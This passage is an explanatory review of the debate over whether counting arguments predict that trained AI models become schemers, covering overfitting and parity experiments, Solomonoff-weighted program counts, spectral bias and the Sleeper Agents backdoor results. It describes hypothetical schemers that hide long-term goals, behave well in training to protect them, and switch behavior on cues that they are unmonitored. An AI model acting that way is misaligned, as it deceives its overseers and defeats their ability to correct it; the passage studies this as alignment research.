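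Belrose and Pope show that networks can represent the bad functions by citing an experiment in which Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for wrong answers on held-out data while fitting them to the training set. The resulting networks had nearly perfect training accuracy but scored below 53% on a test where chance was 50%. Many had weights close to those of the ordinarily trained network, which scored 98.5%, so ordinary training avoids bad solutions even when they are nearby.

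The parity experiments strengthen the case against counting functions, although they also show that networks do overfit on some tasks. Counting predicts that networks will fail on both addition and Abbe and Sandon's parity grids. Networks learn addition but fail on the parity grids, so something other than the number of functions must determine the result.

Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, a much stronger claim than the failure of a counting argument can support.

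### Whether one failed count settles another

Carlsmith makes this point with an example in a reply to the essay. We know only that a man named Bob ate out on Saturday in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. A Chinese restaurant seems a good guess. We then learn that on another occasion he chose among 1,000 movie theaters, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and played golf. Counting would have given the wrong answer there, but this tells us little about where he ate.

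If Bob had sought out Mexican food in another city full of Chinese restaurants, that would be evidence about his tastes, and we should change our guess. Similarly, Carlsmith says the absence of overfitting would count against scheming if it showed that training tends to produce models with some property that schemers lack. He asks what that property is. If it is simplicity, the argument that schemers have simpler goals applies again. If it is behaving alike on training and test data, he replies that schemers do this too, since they pursue the same goal on both.

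Carlsmith is right that the failure of one counting argument doesn't refute the other. But it does reduce how much we can infer about training from a count alone, especially since the experiments offer better predictors for ordinary functions. He agrees that direct evidence about what training favors should outweigh any count.

### Counting programs instead of functions

In the discussion below Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger argues that they should have counted programs, with the weights that Solomonoff used, instead of functions. He says that giving every function equal weight reverses a preference for simplicity, because it favors programs that leave more of their behavior unspecified.

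Suppose a machine reads its program from an endless tape of coin flips. A 100-bit program runs whenever the first 100 flips match it, whatever the later flips are, so it has probability 2^−100. An overfitting program might need 200 bits for its main logic and 1,000 more to set its answers on new inputs. There are 2^1,000 versions of it, each with probability 2^−1,200, so their total probability is 2^−200. The 100-bit program is 2^100 times as probable as all of them combined, so by this count we should expect generalization.

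Hubinger then applies the same method to goals. Suppose, for illustration, that the aligned goal takes 50 bits to specify. Specifying that a goal is long-term takes 20 bits, and specifying which long-term goal it is takes another 40. Each schemer's goal then takes 60 bits, more than the aligned goal, but all the long-term goals together have probability 2^−20, about a billion times that of the aligned goal. The result depends on the assumption that requiring *some* long-term goal takes fewer bits than specifying the aligned one, and Hubinger grants that critics could dispute this.

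He therefore thinks the main reason to expect schemers is that neural networks don't overfit. They find simple patterns that account for a lot of data, and he thinks deception might be such a pattern. He would worry much less if networks tended to memorize.

Hubinger also says that the essay's count follows no consistent formalism. This goes too far, since there are finitely many functions from addition problems to sums, and giving them equal weight is well defined. Equal weighting is a poor model of training, which is what Belrose and Pope set out to show. Belrose objects that Solomonoff's weights build in a strong preference for short programs and that nothing shows they describe neural networks. In another discussion, Belrose writes that it would be shocking if networks' bias toward simple functions had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity.

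Hubinger partly agrees. He says Kolmogorov complexity captures some important facts about how networks generalize and is badly wrong about others. He would prefer to count over the network's actual weights, but thinks researchers don't understand them well enough to do this. Anyone making the argument about schemers must then give a reason to think that Kolmogorov complexity is right about the choice between goals, since it is wrong about other cases, such as parity over many bits.

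Belrose and Pope offer a second parallel argument, about simplicity. An overfitting network could output a constant everywhere outside the training set, which sounds simpler than adding correctly. Carlsmith answers that fitting the training data and then switching to a different function is not simple, and a calculation supports him. The outputs of a function that adds correctly on 992 randomly chosen problems and gives zero on all others show which problems were chosen, so any program for it must contain about 17,900 bits to identify them. A program that always adds needs only a few lines. The parallel fails because a preference for short programs does predict generalization here.

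### Smoothness and a sudden change of behavior

Belrose and Pope also appeal to spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn smooth functions. A schemer has to change its behavior dramatically when subtle cues show that it could escape. They suggest that such a function would be hard to learn in training.

The experiments on spectral bias measured changes in raw inputs such as angles, pixels and bits, but whether a function is smooth depends on how its input is encoded. The inner layers of a large language model may turn a subtle cue in the text into a strong internal signal, such as whether anyone is monitoring the model. A switch in behavior could be a smooth function of that signal even if it is an abrupt function of the text. Experiments haven't shown this, but because it is possible, results on raw inputs don't show how hard the switch would be to learn.

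Hubinger cites his *Sleeper Agents* experiments, in which researchers trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared. Safety training removed the behavior from small models but not from large ones. So a large network can contain a sudden switch and keep it through further training. Because the researchers trained the switch in directly, the result doesn't show that ordinary training would create one. Hubinger had written that the experiments disproved the idea that training naturally removes deceptive reasoning. After another commenter objected, he accepted that this was perhaps too strong, though he still considered the experiments the best evidence available.

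### What remains of the simplicity argument

The simplicity argument for scheming depends on the claims that a schemer is a shorter program and that training favors shorter programs. The evidence on memorization and parity undermines the second claim, so even if a schemer is a shorter program, it doesn't follow that training will find it.

Networks easily learn linear rules with thousands of random coefficients, so a long description of human values would not by itself stop a network from learning them. Similarly, if a schemer's extra reasoning makes its program longer, that alone doesn't show that training disfavors schemers, because training often produces functions with long descriptions. Carlsmith is mainly concerned that the extra reasoning could lower performance in training, regardless of program length.

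None of this shows which goals training favors. The experiments compare functions from inputs to outputs, and researchers could tell which one a network had learned by testing it on new inputs. A schemer and an aligned model may give the same outputs on every test that developers can run, and no one in this exchange calculates a gradient signal or a training time for either. Carlsmith also describes two arguments for scheming that depend on the path of training, not on simplicity. In one, a model acquires a long-term goal early because the goal happens to correlate with good performance, and the model later protects it by doing what training rewards. In the other, giving the model a long-term goal is the smallest change that maximizes its performance. Results on random labels and parity don't refute either argument.
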